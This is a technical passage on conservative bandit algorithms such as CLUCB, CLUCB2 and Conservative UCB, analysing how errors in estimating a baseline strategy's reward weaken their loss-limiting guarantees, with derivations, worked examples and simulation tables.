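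An error of 0.13% is small compared with a tolerance of 10%, but such errors can add up. *Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) estimates the bias in the combined effect of many features launched at Airbnb. This bias matters when a company calculates its current baseline by adding the reported gains from all later launches to an old measurement. If each of 50 launches added 0.1% less than its test reported, the calculated baseline would be about 5% too high. Averaging recent records of the current strategy avoids this, because the average already includes the launches' actual effects.

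## What an error in the baseline estimate does to the guarantee

Even a careful estimate from good logs will be slightly wrong, and CLUCB treats it as exact. Kazerouni and colleagues do not work out how much such an error affects their guarantee, but the effect can be derived from their safety test in a few lines of algebra.

### From the estimate to the guarantee

The baseline's true expected reward in round i is r(bᵢ), and the company's estimate of it is r(bᵢ) + eᵢ, so the error eᵢ is positive when the estimate is too high. Σ denotes a sum over all rounds up to now, Σ_E over the exploratory rounds, including the proposed one, and Σ_B over the baseline rounds. L is the lowest total expected reward that CLUCB's confidence set allows for the exploratory rounds.

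1. CLUCB takes the proposed action only if L + Σ_B [r(bᵢ) + eᵢ] ≥ (1 − α) Σ [r(bᵢ) + eᵢ].
2. If the confidence set contains the true weights, the exploratory rounds really earn at least L. The system's true total is then at least L + Σ_B r(bᵢ).
3. By step 1, L + Σ_B r(bᵢ) is at least (1 − α) Σ [r(bᵢ) + eᵢ] − Σ_B eᵢ.
4. Splitting Σ eᵢ into its exploratory and baseline parts gives

true total ≥ (1 − α) Σ r(bᵢ) + (1 − α) Σ_E eᵢ − α Σ_B eᵢ.

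These steps cover the rounds in which the test passes. When the test fails, the system plays the baseline, which raises the true total by r(bᵢ) and the right side by (1 − α) r(bᵢ) − αeᵢ. The difference is α times the estimate, so the inequality still holds as long as no estimate is negative.

The first term on the right is the original guarantee, and the other two are the effects of errors in the baseline estimate. In an exploratory round, the estimate enters only the requirement, with weight 1 − α. In a baseline round, it enters both the credit and the requirement, so most of the error cancels, leaving a weight of α. With a tolerance of 10%, an error in an exploratory round has nine times the effect of the same error in a baseline round, in the opposite direction.

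### An estimate that is always too low

Suppose the usual design has a true click rate of 0.50 for every visitor and Zonlex's estimate is 0.475. If a share f of the rounds is exploratory and the error is e in every round, the inequality becomes

true average per round ≥ (1 − α) × 0.50 + e × (f − α).

The table gives the largest loss that this permits with α = 0.1, as a percentage of what the baseline would have earned.

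| Exploratory share of rounds | Estimate 0.475 | Estimate 0.50 | Estimate 0.525 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| 90% | 14% | 10% | 6% |
| nearly 100% | 14.5% | 10% | 5.5% |

A system that explores most of the time may thus lose 14.5%, although the company promised a loss of no more than 10%. In general, underestimating the baseline by a fraction u of its true value raises the permitted loss by as much as (1 − α)u. With a 10% limit, a 1% underestimate adds at most 0.9 percentage points, which many companies could accept.

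The 14.5% is an upper limit, and the usual loss is probably well below it. CLUCB values new designs at the pessimistic end of its confidence set, so they often get more clicks than that estimate, and it drops poor designs as it learns. But the guarantee is meant to hold even when the new designs turn out badly, and in that case underestimating the baseline raises the permitted loss by 45%, from 0.05 to 0.0725 clicks per visitor.

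A one-off allowance does not solve the problem, because the error adds up over time. Cheng studies a constraint with a reserve, a fixed amount of reward that the system may lose on top of the tolerance, and notes that a larger reserve does not make an incorrect safety calculation valid. Here the underestimate can cause an extra loss of 0.0225 clicks in every exploratory round, so a reserve of 100 clicks would cover about 4,400 such rounds. The constraint in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) limits the expected loss relative to the baseline to an amount that grows only logarithmically with time. In a test of that constraint, the accumulated error from a constant underestimate would soon exceed the whole allowance.

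An underestimate can also make Conservative UCB keep losing clicks without violating the constraint. Wu and colleagues' algorithm uses the baseline's estimated reward both to choose which action to propose and to test whether that action is safe. Suppose the usual design has a true click rate of 0.50 but an estimated rate of 0.475, and a new design has a true rate of 0.48. The new design looks better than the usual one and passes the test, so the algorithm can keep showing it indefinitely and lose 0.02 clicks per visitor, or 20,000 clicks in a million visits. CLUCB chooses its proposals from its confidence set alone, so it can still learn that the usual design is better.

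### An estimate that is always too high

If the estimate is too high, the cumulative constraint still holds as long as rewards are never negative. The proof has two cases. Suppose the baseline earns the same expected reward in every round and the estimate is too high by a constant amount.

- If at least a share α of the rounds is exploratory, then f − α is not negative. The error term in the inequality above can only raise the minimum, so the system earns at least what the guarantee requires.
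- If less than a share α is exploratory, the baseline made more than a share 1 − α of the decisions. Those rounds alone earn more than (1 − α) times the baseline's total, even if every exploratory round earned nothing.

Wu and colleagues use these two cases to show that their test remains safe when an upper confidence bound replaces the baseline's unknown reward. *Conservative Contextual Combinatorial Cascading Bandit* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives a short version of the proof for systems that recommend a list of items to a user who reads from the top and stops at some point.

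When the baseline's reward varies between situations, the proof still works if every estimate is too high by the same percentage, because its two cases then apply to shares of the baseline's reward instead of shares of rounds. The guarantee can fail if every estimate is too high by the same number of points. Suppose 5 visitors see new designs and 95 see the usual one. The baseline would earn an average of 0.7 clicks from each of the 5 and 0.1 from each of the 95, but every estimate is 0.1 too high. The baseline would have earned 13 clicks in total, so the guarantee requires 11.7. The test counts 95 × 0.2 = 19 clicks from the usual design and requires a total of 0.9 × (5 × 0.8 + 19) = 20.7, so the new designs need to earn only 1.7 clicks to pass. The true total can then be as low as 9.5 + 1.7 = 11.2, nearly 14% below the baseline.

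Overestimating the baseline usually slows learning. Suppose again that the true rate is 0.50 everywhere and that a new design's lower bound has reached 0.40. With the correct estimate, each baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget and each round with the new design uses 0.05, so half of the visitors can see the new design. That share falls to 42% if the estimate is 0.525 and rises to 63% if it is 0.475.

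An overestimate of 11% uses up the whole tolerance. The estimate is then 0.556, and 90% of it is 0.50, so a system that explored all the time would have to match the existing design exactly. An overestimate may also make Conservative UCB stop exploring too early. If the estimate is 0.525 and the best new design has a true rate of 0.51, the algorithm will eventually settle on the existing design, losing 0.01 per visitor.

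### Errors that average to zero

An estimate can be exactly right on average and still permit a larger loss than a constant underestimate. Suppose the true rate is 0.50 for everyone, but the company's estimate is 0.55 for half of the visitors and 0.45 for the other half. In the worst case, the system plays the baseline for the first half and tries new designs on the second. Over 1,000 visitors, the test requires 0.9 × 500 = 450 clicks in total and credits the baseline rounds with 500 × 0.55 = 275, so the new designs need only 175. The baseline rounds actually earn 250, so the true total can be as low as 425, which is 15% below the baseline's 500.

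When the errors sum to zero, the two error terms in the inequality combine into one. The guarantee falls by exactly Σ_B eᵢ, the amount by which the company overestimates its baseline rounds. In the earlier example with phone and desktop users, Zonlex used an overall average of 0.5 and overestimated its baseline rounds by 40 clicks. The permitted loss therefore rises from 50 clicks to 90, or from 10% to 18%.

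The test itself creates this harmful pattern of errors, because it is easier to pass for visitors whose baseline reward the company underestimates. Suppose the same two groups are offered a new design with a lower bound of 0.42. For a visitor with an estimate of 0.45, the requirement is 0.405, so showing the new design appears to add 0.015 to the budget. For a visitor with an estimate of 0.55, the requirement is 0.495, so showing it appears to subtract 0.075. If the algorithm keeps proposing the design, everyone in the first group will see it, but only about 54% of the second group will. If the design's true rate is also 0.42, the system loses 12.3%, even though the errors were unrelated to the visitors' behaviour.

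Checking the overall average would not reveal any of this, so a company has to compare the baseline's estimated and actual rewards separately for situations where the algorithm explores and situations where it plays the baseline. The comparison is easy where the algorithm plays the baseline, because the system records the baseline's rewards there. For the other situations, the system has to play the baseline some of the time when the algorithm would otherwise explore.

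Under the stage-wise constraint, errors in different rounds cannot offset each other. If an algorithm accepts a new action whenever its lower bound reaches (1 − α) times the estimate, then with α = 0.1 an estimate of 0.45 permits an expected reward of 0.405, which is 19% below the true 0.50. An overestimate can also break the constraint when the algorithm explores by mixing a random part into the baseline's action, because the permitted size of the random part increases with the baseline's reward. With the weight that Afsharrad and colleagues use and S = 1, an estimate of 0.55 raises the weight from 3.3% to 3.5%, and the worst-case loss rises from 10% to about 10.6%, slightly over the limit.

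### The cost of a safety margin

The simplest protection is to enforce a smaller tolerance than the one promised. If the estimate may be too low by a fraction u of the true value, the enforced tolerance α′ must satisfy

(1 − α′)(1 − u) = 1 − α, or α′ = (α − u)/(1 − u).

If the baseline estimate may be 5% too low, the system must enforce a tolerance of (0.10 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 5.3%, to keep the true tolerance at 10%.

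A smaller tolerance α increases the regret that the constraint can add. In Wu and colleagues' bound, this extra regret is proportional to 1/α, so a 5% margin nearly doubles it. In Garcelon and colleagues' bound for their contextual algorithm, the corresponding term is proportional to 1/α², so the same margin multiplies it by 3.6. The table applies both rules to a promised tolerance of 10%.

| Estimate may be too low by | Tolerance to enforce | Extra regret, if proportional to 1/α | Extra regret, if proportional to 1/α² |
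|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | × 1.1 | × 1.2 |
| 2% | 8.2% | × 1.2 | × 1.5 |
| 5% | 5.3% | × 1.9 | × 3.6 |
| 8% | 2.2% | × 4.6 | × 21 |
| 10% | 0% | no budget | no budget |

These are upper bounds, so the actual increase may be smaller. The last row doesn't depend on the bounds, however. If the estimate may be 10% too low, the enforced tolerance is zero and a baseline round adds nothing to the budget, so the system can never try a design it knows nothing about.

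The margin also protects against errors that differ between situations, as long as no estimate is off by more than the fraction u in either direction and the promised tolerance is at most 50%. So u must cover the largest error in any situation, which may be far larger than the error in the overall average. In the earlier example with 730,000 impressions spread over 1,000 situations, the overall average was accurate to 1%, but the averages for individual situations were accurate only to 32%, an error too large for a 10% tolerance.

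A company can reduce the cost by using different figures for the two kinds of round. Subtracting (1 − α) times the baseline rounds' reward from both sides of the cumulative constraint gives

Σ_E r(aᵢ) + α Σ_B r(bᵢ) ≥ (1 − α) Σ_E r(bᵢ).

The baseline's reward now appears on the left only for baseline rounds and on the right only for exploratory ones. The company can use the lowest plausible value on the left and the highest plausible value on the right. Deb and colleagues do this in their version for pairwise preferences and prove by induction that it is safe. Each entry in the account is at most the true change in the budget, so the true budget is never below the recorded budget, which the test keeps from becoming negative.

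Suppose Zonlex estimates the rate at 0.50, and the true rate lies between 0.475 and 0.526. If the estimate is 5% below the true rate, the true rate is 0.526. The next table compares the two methods with the case where a company knows the rate is exactly 0.50.

| Method | Added by a baseline round | Required from an exploratory round | Share of visitors who can see a design with lower bound 0.40 |
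|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value known | 0.050 | 0.450 | 50% |
| Smaller tolerance of 5.3% | 0.026 | 0.474 | 26% |
| Separate upper and lower values | 0.0475 | 0.474 | 39% |

Both methods require the same reward from an exploratory round, but using the smaller tolerance also applies the stricter standard to baseline rounds, which wastes almost half of the budget they add. With separate values, the system could still explore even if the estimate might be 10% too low, because each baseline round would still add to the budget. Algorithms that learn the baseline's reward during operation also narrow the range as new data come in.

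### The chance that the range itself is wrong

All these calculations assume that the algorithm's confidence set contains the truth, an assumption that fails with probability at most δ. If the company takes its range for the baseline from logs, that range can also miss the true value, with probability δ_b. The guarantee requires both the set and the range to be correct, so it can fail with probability up to δ + δ_b, whether or not the two failures are independent.

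The strength of the guarantee depends mostly on whichever is larger, δ or the probability that the baseline interval is wrong. Kazerouni and colleagues set δ to 0.001 in their simulations. A company that used the same δ but took a standard 95% interval from its logs could guarantee the constraint only with probability 94.9%, not 99.9%.

Deb and colleagues suggest splitting the total failure probability evenly. For a total of 1%, the company would run the algorithm with δ = 0.005 and compute a 99.5% interval from the logs. That interval is 43% wider than a 95% interval from the same records, and narrowing it to the same width takes about twice as many records. In the example with a click rate of 5%, estimating the rate to within 1% of its value would take about 1.5 million independent impressions instead of 730,000.

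One interval for the baseline's overall average reward is enough only if the algorithm uses just that average. If it needs the baseline's reward in each situation, the intervals for all situations must hold at the same time. With 1,000 situations, the company can allow each interval a failure probability of δ_b/1,000. If the company recomputes the interval every round, the failure probabilities across rounds must also sum to at most δ_b. Deb and colleagues propose 6δ_b/(π²t²) for round t, which sums to δ_b over an unlimited number of rounds. The company doesn't need to divide δ_b if it fixes a single interval before launch and the reward stays constant.

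If a fixed interval misses the true value, it does so in every round, and the excess loss continues until someone notices. A δ_b of 5% therefore means a 5% chance that all decisions rest on a wrong figure, not that 5% of them do. This 5% doesn't include the risk of faults in the log.

### Two meanings of the promise

The size of the error also depends on what the company has promised. Kazerouni and colleagues write that the baseline can be either a fixed value or the performance of a strategy. These give different promises when conditions change. A company might promise at least 90% of what its old strategy would earn today, which suits a manager who wants to know whether the learning system does harm. Or it might promise at least 90% of what the strategy earned last year, which suits a company like Zonlex that has to pay its bills whatever causes its revenue to fall.

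Under the second promise, the requirement contains no estimation error because the company chose the fixed level itself. The uncertainty is instead in how much the system is earning. Suppose the fixed level is 0.50 but the usual design now has a click rate of 0.44. If the system credits every baseline round with 0.50 clicks, then after 1,000 such rounds it records 500 clicks against a requirement of 450, although it has earned only about 440. The proof that an overestimate is harmless does not apply here, because the requirement no longer falls with the baseline's true reward.

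The company can avoid this error by counting the rewards it actually receives. But then the baseline may no longer be a safe choice, because a baseline round changes the budget on average by today's click rate minus 0.45, which is negative if the click rate is below 0.45.

| Baseline's click rate today | Average change in budget per baseline round | Required average as a share of today's baseline |
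|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +0.15 | 75% |
| 0.50 | +0.05 | 90% |
| 0.46 | +0.01 | 98% |
| 0.44 | −0.01 | 102% |

Once the usual design falls below 0.45, showing it no longer restores the budget. A budget of 5 clicks would last about 500 visits. After that, the test would reject any new design not proven good enough, and the system would keep showing the old one and fall further behind, just when a better design would be most valuable. Cheng notes that without a fallback certain not to reduce the budget, a system must stop when no action passes the test. A website that stops showing pages earns nothing, so a company that promises a fixed level should decide in advance what to do in this case, such as setting aside a limited sum for exploration or renegotiating the level.

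The first row of the table shows the opposite problem. If the usual design improves to 0.60, the fixed promise is easy to keep, but the system may earn 25% less than the usual design would have.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* gives a clean version of the fixed promise. Its constraint on received rewards, known as a sample-path constraint, must hold in every round:

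reward received in rounds 1 to t ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t.

Here μ₀ is the constant reward of the default action. The examples are a start-up that must earn enough to service its debt and an investor who can always leave money in a bank deposit. The paper's algorithm tries another action only when the constraint would still hold if that action yielded nothing. With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, it plays the default nine times and then tries something new. If that yields 1, the total reward is 5.5, and the algorithm can try non-default actions in both of the next two rounds even if the first yields nothing, because the total required by round 12 is only 5.4.

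This guarantee holds with certainty because the default action always gives the same reward and the algorithm's test uses no estimates. Wu and colleagues earlier applied the same constraint to problems where the other rewards can follow any pattern. The extra regret in their bound is proportional to 1/(αμ₀)² there, compared with 1/(αμ₀) in the standard setting.

Few companies have a default whose reward is as predictable as a bank deposit's. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution* allows a random default reward if it stays within a known range whose lower end is above zero. A single visit to Zonlex's page doesn't meet this condition, because half of the visitors don't click and so earn it nothing. The paper also explains that an estimate of the average reward, μ₀, would not help, since earlier algorithms could learn μ₀ from data only because their constraints concerned expected rewards.

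## Learning the baseline's reward while the system runs

A safety margin protects against a range of baseline values that the company fixes in advance. An algorithm can also start with a wide range and narrow it during operation, because every baseline round measures the baseline's reward. The constraint ensures many of these measurements. With a tolerance of 10%, Zonlex shows its usual design to nine of the first ten visitors anyway.

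The safety test still uses a low value for the baseline's credit and a high value for the requirement, as with the fixed range, but both now come from a confidence set that shrinks as data accumulate.

### Where the two values enter the test

How much this matters depends on how the company writes the test. Suppose Zonlex is deciding whether round 1,000 should be exploratory. If it is, 200 of the 1,000 rounds will have been exploratory and 800 will have used the baseline. The lower bound for the new designs is 0.40 clicks per visitor, or 80 clicks over those 200 rounds. The usual design's click rate is 0.50, but the algorithm can only bound it between 0.48 and 0.52.

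The obvious method is to keep CLUCB's test, using the low value for the credit and the high value for the requirement. The credit is then 80 + 800 × 0.48 = 464 clicks and the requirement is 0.9 × 1,000 × 0.52 = 468, so the test fails. With the exact value, it would pass by 30 clicks. The test fails with the two values because it counts the 800 baseline rounds at 0.48 in the credit and 0.52 in the requirement, although they have only one true value. Baseline rounds therefore add nothing to the budget until the low value exceeds 90% of the high one.

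The rearranged constraint from the previous section avoids most of this loss, because each baseline round then counts only once, with a weight of α.

| Form of the test | Credit | Requirement | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value, after cancelling | 80 + 0.1 × 800 × 0.50 = 120 | 0.9 × 200 × 0.50 = 90 | 30 |
| Two values, before cancelling | 80 + 800 × 0.48 = 464 | 0.9 × 1,000 × 0.52 = 468 | −4 |
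| Two values, after cancelling | 80 + 0.1 × 800 × 0.48 = 118.4 | 0.9 × 200 × 0.52 = 93.6 | 24.8 |
| High value throughout, after cancelling | 80 + 0.1 × 800 × 0.52 = 121.6 | 0.9 × 200 × 0.52 = 93.6 | 28 |

CLUCB2, the version of CLUCB for an unknown baseline, uses the third form. Wu and colleagues use the last form for Conservative UCB. It is safe in their setting, although it looks unsafe because it overvalues the credit.

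### Conservative UCB with an unknown baseline

Write N for the number of baseline rounds so far and U₀ for the upper confidence bound on the baseline's reward. The modified test of Wu and colleagues accepts the proposed action if

(sum of the lower bounds of all exploratory rounds, including the proposed one) + [N − (1 − α)t] × U₀ ≥ 0.

If the bracket is negative, a high U₀ makes the test stricter. If the bracket is zero or positive, the baseline rounds alone satisfy the constraint, by the two-case argument in the previous section. So if rewards are never negative, the algorithm can always give a share α of its rounds to exploration without knowing anything about the baseline's reward. Zonlex still tries its first new design in round 10, when the bracket is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

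The value of U₀ matters once the algorithm attempts to explore more than that. In the first section's example, the surplus of 6 clicks in round 200 was enough for 40 more tries of the new design. The bracket is again zero in that round, so the surplus is still 6 clicks. But if U₀ is 0.6, each try can use up to 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.24 clicks instead of 0.15, so the surplus is enough for only 25 tries.

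This form of the test needs a baseline whose expected reward is the same in every round. Otherwise, an overestimate can break the guarantee, as the previous section showed. Wang and colleagues can apply the same test to recommended lists because their baseline is one fixed list. They calculate its value using the upper bounds from their confidence set.

The next table shows estimates of how quickly the penalty for not knowing μ₀ shrinks. They use the simpler of Wu and colleagues' two interval formulas, scaled to clicks, with δ = 0.05. The usual design's observed click rate stays at 0.50, and the single new design's lower bound stays at 0.40.

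| Baseline rounds so far | Upper bound on the baseline | Share of visitors who can see the new design |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.54 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 0.51 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.505 | 48% |
| Exact value known | 0.50 | 50% |

These intervals are wider than ordinary ones because they must hold in every round at once. The second formula performs better in practice, so the early rows are probably too pessimistic. A site with a few hundred visitors a day would still explore noticeably less for months than it could with the exact value.

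The algorithm now also uses the baseline's interval to choose which action to propose. It compares the usual design's upper bound with those of the new designs, and the usual design's interval keeps narrowing around the true value. In the previous section, a fixed estimate that was 5% too low could make Conservative UCB keep a worse design indefinitely. The modified algorithm can correct this mistake because it returns to the usual design when that design has the highest upper bound.

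When the test rejects a proposal, Conservative UCB normally plays the default. Wu and colleagues note that it could instead play the action with the highest lower bound, which is at least as good as the default when μ₀ is known. This is no longer safe when μ₀ is unknown. If the default's true rate is 0.50 but its lower bound is 0.45, the algorithm could choose a design with a lower bound of 0.46 that earns less than the default. To be safe, a company would have to wait until the new design's lower bound reached the default's *upper* bound.

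### The price in regret

Wu and colleagues prove that regret has the same order whether or not the algorithm knows μ₀. In their bound for a known baseline, the main term for the cost of the constraint is

(6L/(αμ₀)) × Σ Δ₀/max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ),

where Δ₀ is the gap between the default and the best action, Δᵢ is the gap between alternative i and the best action, and the sum covers all alternatives. Their Theorem 5, for an unknown baseline, replaces the 6 with a 7. It also adds 4L/Δ₀ + Δ₀ for the default itself, which the algorithm now has to learn about like any other action.

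For the simulated problem from the first section, with α = 0.1, the terms proportional to L total 360L when the baseline's reward is known and 450L when it is unknown, an increase of 25%.

The increase is small because the algorithm also measures the baseline during the rounds that restore the budget. The proof has two cases. If the algorithm has played the default fewer than about 4L/Δ₀² times, those rounds can't have lost much reward. If it has played the default more often, the upper bound exceeds the true value by at most Δ₀/2, so the test is only slightly stricter than it would be with the exact value.

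The exact constants are not fully justified, because both proofs assume at one step that a confidence bound lies within half the interval's width of the true mean. The bound can be a full width away when the estimate is off. Correcting this raises the constants but does not change the order.

As noted in the first section, the lower bound of order K/(αμ₀) on regret applies to any algorithm that meets the constraint, even one that knows μ₀ exactly. The upper bound for an unknown baseline exceeds the lower bounds by at most a factor of order L, so having to learn μ₀ increases worst-case regret by at most that factor, which grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

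Wu and colleagues also simulated both versions, averaging about 4,000 runs for each point in their graphs. In one experiment they fixed the horizon at 10,000 rounds and varied α from 0 to 1, and in the other they fixed α at 0.1 and varied the horizon. The difference between the versions was relatively small. The version with a known μ₀ did better even at α = 1, where there is effectively no constraint, because knowing the exact value of one action also helps an algorithm choose between actions.

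The simulation covers the easiest case for learning a baseline, with one fixed default, no differences between visitors, and a reward of 0.5. If the reward were instead a click rate of 0.5%, the relative error after the same number of rounds would be about 14 times as large.

### CLUCB2, step by step

When the baseline's reward depends on the situation, the algorithm has to bound what the baseline would have earned from visitors who never saw it. CLUCB2 does this with a single confidence set for the unknown weights of the features. Kazerouni and colleagues have it keep three running totals of features:

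- those of the actions it took in exploratory rounds
- those of the actions the baseline policy would have taken in the same rounds
- those of the baseline actions it took in baseline rounds

In each round, the algorithm then goes through these steps:

1. Ask the baseline policy which action it would take for this visitor.
2. Propose the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the confidence set.
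3. Find the lowest total reward that the set allows for the exploratory rounds, including the proposed one.
4. Find the lowest total that the set allows for the baseline rounds. If it is less than the number of baseline rounds times r_l, use that product instead. Here r_l is a lower limit on the baseline's reward that the company supplies.
5. Add α times the result of step 4 to the result of step 3. This is the credit.
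6. Find the highest total reward that the baseline could have earned in the exploratory rounds, including the current one, and multiply it by 1 − α. This is the requirement.
7. Take the proposed action if the credit reaches the requirement, and otherwise play the baseline.
8. Update the confidence set with the observed reward, whichever action was played.

CLUCB skips the last step after baseline rounds, but CLUCB2 needs it because those rounds are its most direct evidence about the baseline. CLUCB2 also keeps only weights that were in all its earlier confidence sets, so the set can never grow. The proof of its regret bound relies on this rule, but the rule can slow the calculations. Kazerouni and colleagues expect the sets to shrink without it once there are enough data, so a company could drop it after a while.

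The limit r_l matters most at the start. Suppose that for Zonlex r_l = 0.3, the confidence set still permits a baseline reward of 1, and a new design might earn nothing. The first exploratory round requires a credit of 0.9, and each baseline round adds 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the algorithm must play the baseline 30 times first. Conservative UCB needs only nine baseline rounds because its test doesn't depend on the size of the reward at that stage.

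CLUCB2 therefore still needs some prior knowledge of the baseline. Setting r_l too low delays exploration, and setting it too high can break the guarantee. The company must also supply limits on the noise and the size of the weights, and the expected reward must be a weighted sum of the features.

With a fixed estimate of the baseline's reward, the algorithm explores most where the company's estimate is too low. CLUCB2 reduces this problem by using the highest plausible value of that reward instead. Where the reward is poorly known, the requirement is high and the algorithm is more likely to play the baseline, which improves the estimate.

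### What CLUCB2's bound gives up

The part of the regret that grows with time has the same rate for CLUCB and CLUCB2: √T times a logarithmic factor, where T is the number of rounds. In both cases, the number of baseline rounds also has a limit that doesn't depend on T. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Kazerouni and colleagues show that this limit is of order

- d²/[αr_l(Δ_l + αr_l)] for CLUCB
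- d²/(αr_l)² for CLUCB2

where d is the number of features and Δ_l is the smallest gap between the best action and the baseline's action in any round. If the baseline is sometimes optimal, Δ_l is zero and the two orders are the same. If the baseline is always clearly worse than the best action, CLUCB's limit is lower. With α = 0.1, r_l = 0.5 and Δ_l = 0.2, for example, it is 80d², compared with 400d² for CLUCB2.

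The difference comes from how the proofs treat exploratory rounds. CLUCB's optimistic estimate of its chosen action's reward is at least as high as the best action's true reward. With a known baseline, this estimate exceeds the baseline's reward by at least Δ_l in every exploratory round. In the proof for CLUCB2, Kazerouni and colleagues have to use the baseline's highest plausible reward. They can show only that this is no higher than the chosen action's highest plausible reward, so the gap Δ_l no longer appears in the bound for these rounds. This weakens the guarantee, but it doesn't prove that CLUCB2 plays a poor baseline more often.

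Both limits depend on r_l, the baseline's reward in its least rewarding situation, and CLUCB2's limit depends on it quadratically. For a page with a click rate of 5%, 20 features and α = 0.1, the expression for CLUCB2 is 400/0.005² = 16 million baseline rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is about 15 months of traffic at Complex, the media site with 35,000 requests a day. The algorithm may well need far fewer rounds, but a company can't use this bound to plan how long the cautious phase will last.

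Simulations could show how cautious CLUCB2 is in practice, but the published paper includes them only for CLUCB. One reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS asked Kazerouni and colleagues to run the same experiments with CLUCB2 "because it works in a more realistic setting".

A second reviewer asked whether the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ in each round separately or in all rounds together. If δ = 0.001 applied separately to each of the simulation's 40,000 rounds, a failure at some point could be almost certain. The published paper states that, for both algorithms, the guarantee holds in all rounds together with probability 1 − δ.

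### The stage-wise constraint

The stage-wise constraint has no running total in which terms could cancel. For this case, Moradipari and colleagues give an algorithm, SCLTS2, that accepts an action only if the action's lowest plausible reward is at least (1 − α) times the highest plausible reward of the baseline's action for the same visitor. If it finds no such action, or has too few data in some direction, it plays the baseline's action with a small random part mixed in. These fallback rounds provide information about other actions as well as the baseline.

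The bound on the number of fallback rounds still grows logarithmically with time, but not knowing the baseline's reward multiplies it by (2 − α)². The algorithm now has to account for uncertainty in the baseline's reward as well as the proposed action's. The baseline's uncertainty has a weight of 1 − α, so the total is up to 1 + (1 − α) = 2 − α times as large as when the baseline is known. The amount of data needed grows with the square of the uncertainty, so with a tolerance of 10% (α = 0.1), the bound is 1.9² ≈ 3.6 times as large.

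Moradipari and colleagues describe this as the only effect of the missing information, but their detailed bound contains another. With a known baseline, the permitted weight of the random part was αr_l/(S + r_h). SCLTS2 replaces r_h, the baseline's highest reward, with 1, the highest reward any action can have. In the first section's example, with α = 0.1, S = 1 and a baseline reward of 0.5, this lowers the weight from 1/30 to 1/40. The leading term of the bound grows with the inverse square of the weight, so it rises by another factor of 1.8, to about 6.4 times its value for a known baseline. Like CLUCB2, SCLTS2 also needs r_l in advance.

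### Charging twice for the same uncertainty

Most of these tests compare the worst case for the new action with the best case for the baseline. Those two cases may be impossible at the same time. Cheng shows this with two identical actions. Suppose the usual design and an exact copy of it both have a click rate between 0.45 and 0.55. With a tolerance of 10%, a test with separate bounds computes

0.45 − 0.9 × 0.55 = −0.045

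and rejects the copy. But the copy must have the same click rate μ as the original, so the true difference is μ − 0.9μ = 0.1μ, which is at least 0.045. The separate bounds charge the same uncertainty twice, and the extra charge is (1 − α) times the width of the interval, here 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09 clicks per visitor.

New designs are rarely exact copies, but they often share most of their features with the old one. If an analyst is unsure about the general click rate of the site, this uncertainty affects both designs equally and mostly cancels in a comparison. Cheng therefore puts a bound on the difference itself. With x(a) and x(b) for the features of the new action and the baseline's action, let

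z = x(a) − (1 − α)x(b).

The expected reward of the new action minus the required reward is zᵀθ, where θ stands for the unknown weights. Its lower bound is

zᵀθ̂ − β√(zᵀV⁻¹z),

with θ̂ as the estimated weights and β and V as in the second section. A test with separate bounds has the same first term but subtracts β√(x(a)ᵀV⁻¹x(a)) + (1 − α)β√(x(b)ᵀV⁻¹x(b)), which is never smaller than the amount in the shared bound.

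Suppose we estimate that pages have a click rate of 0.50 ± 0.05 and that a new banner adds 0.01 ± 0.03, with independent errors. The estimated click rate for a page with the banner is then 0.51, with an uncertainty of √(0.05² + 0.03²) = 0.058.

| | Estimated surplus over the requirement | Uncertainty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 0.51 − 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.06 | 0.058 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.103 | −0.043 |
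| Shared bound | 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.01 = 0.06 | √(0.005² + 0.03²) = 0.030 | +0.030 |

Showing the banner adds to the budget. The shared bound makes this visible because only a tenth of the uncertainty about the general click rate remains in the comparison. With separate bounds, showing the banner appears to use up budget.

Given the same data, the shared bound accepts every action that separate bounds accept. This does not guarantee a higher reward in the long run, because the two tests soon lead to different actions and therefore different data. CLUCB2 and SCLTS2 both take the minimum for the new actions and the maximum for the baseline separately, so they count the uncertainty twice.

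### Revaluing past decisions

Bounding the difference in each round still leaves the early bounds too pessimistic. Cheng's basic method adds each round's lower bound to the budget when it makes the decision and never revises that amount. Suppose Zonlex shows the banner to 20 visitors while its effect is still uncertain by ±0.20. Each showing has a lower bound of about 0.06 − 0.20 = −0.14, so the 20 together reduce the recorded budget by 2.8 clicks. A baseline round adds at least 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, so making up the loss takes about 62 baseline rounds. If later data reduce the uncertainty to ±0.03, the total lower bound for the same 20 showings rises to about 0.6 clicks, but the recorded budget doesn't change.

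The improved method, prefix refresh, recalculates the whole history with current estimates. It adds the z vectors of all past rounds and the proposed round, then applies the lower-bound formula to the sum. The budget is the higher of this new bound and the one carried forward. The algorithm needs both because a new confidence set can occasionally give a worse bound than an old one, and a bound that was valid earlier remains valid. Conservative UCB and CLUCB2 also revalue past rounds, but with separate bounds.

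Cheng tested these methods in simulations with five features and a choice of 32 new actions in each round. Each run began with 20 historical observations, followed by 200 rounds of operation with a tolerance of 5%. The historical observations either covered varied actions or came only from the baseline, as many companies' logs do. The table shows how often each method played the baseline and how much more reward it earned than the baseline would have, averaged over 256 runs.

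| Method | Varied history: baseline rounds | Varied history: gain | Baseline-only history: baseline rounds | Baseline-only history: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds, never revalued | 88.2% | 0.84% | 94.1% | 0.07% |
| Shared bound, never revalued | 19.4% | 5.57% | 91.8% | 0.11% |
| Shared bound with prefix refresh | 0.5% | 6.06% | 12.1% | 1.90% |
| Separate bounds, revalued each round | 81.6% | 1.24% | 83.8% | 0.25% |
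| No safety test | 0% | 6.13% | 0% | 2.72% |

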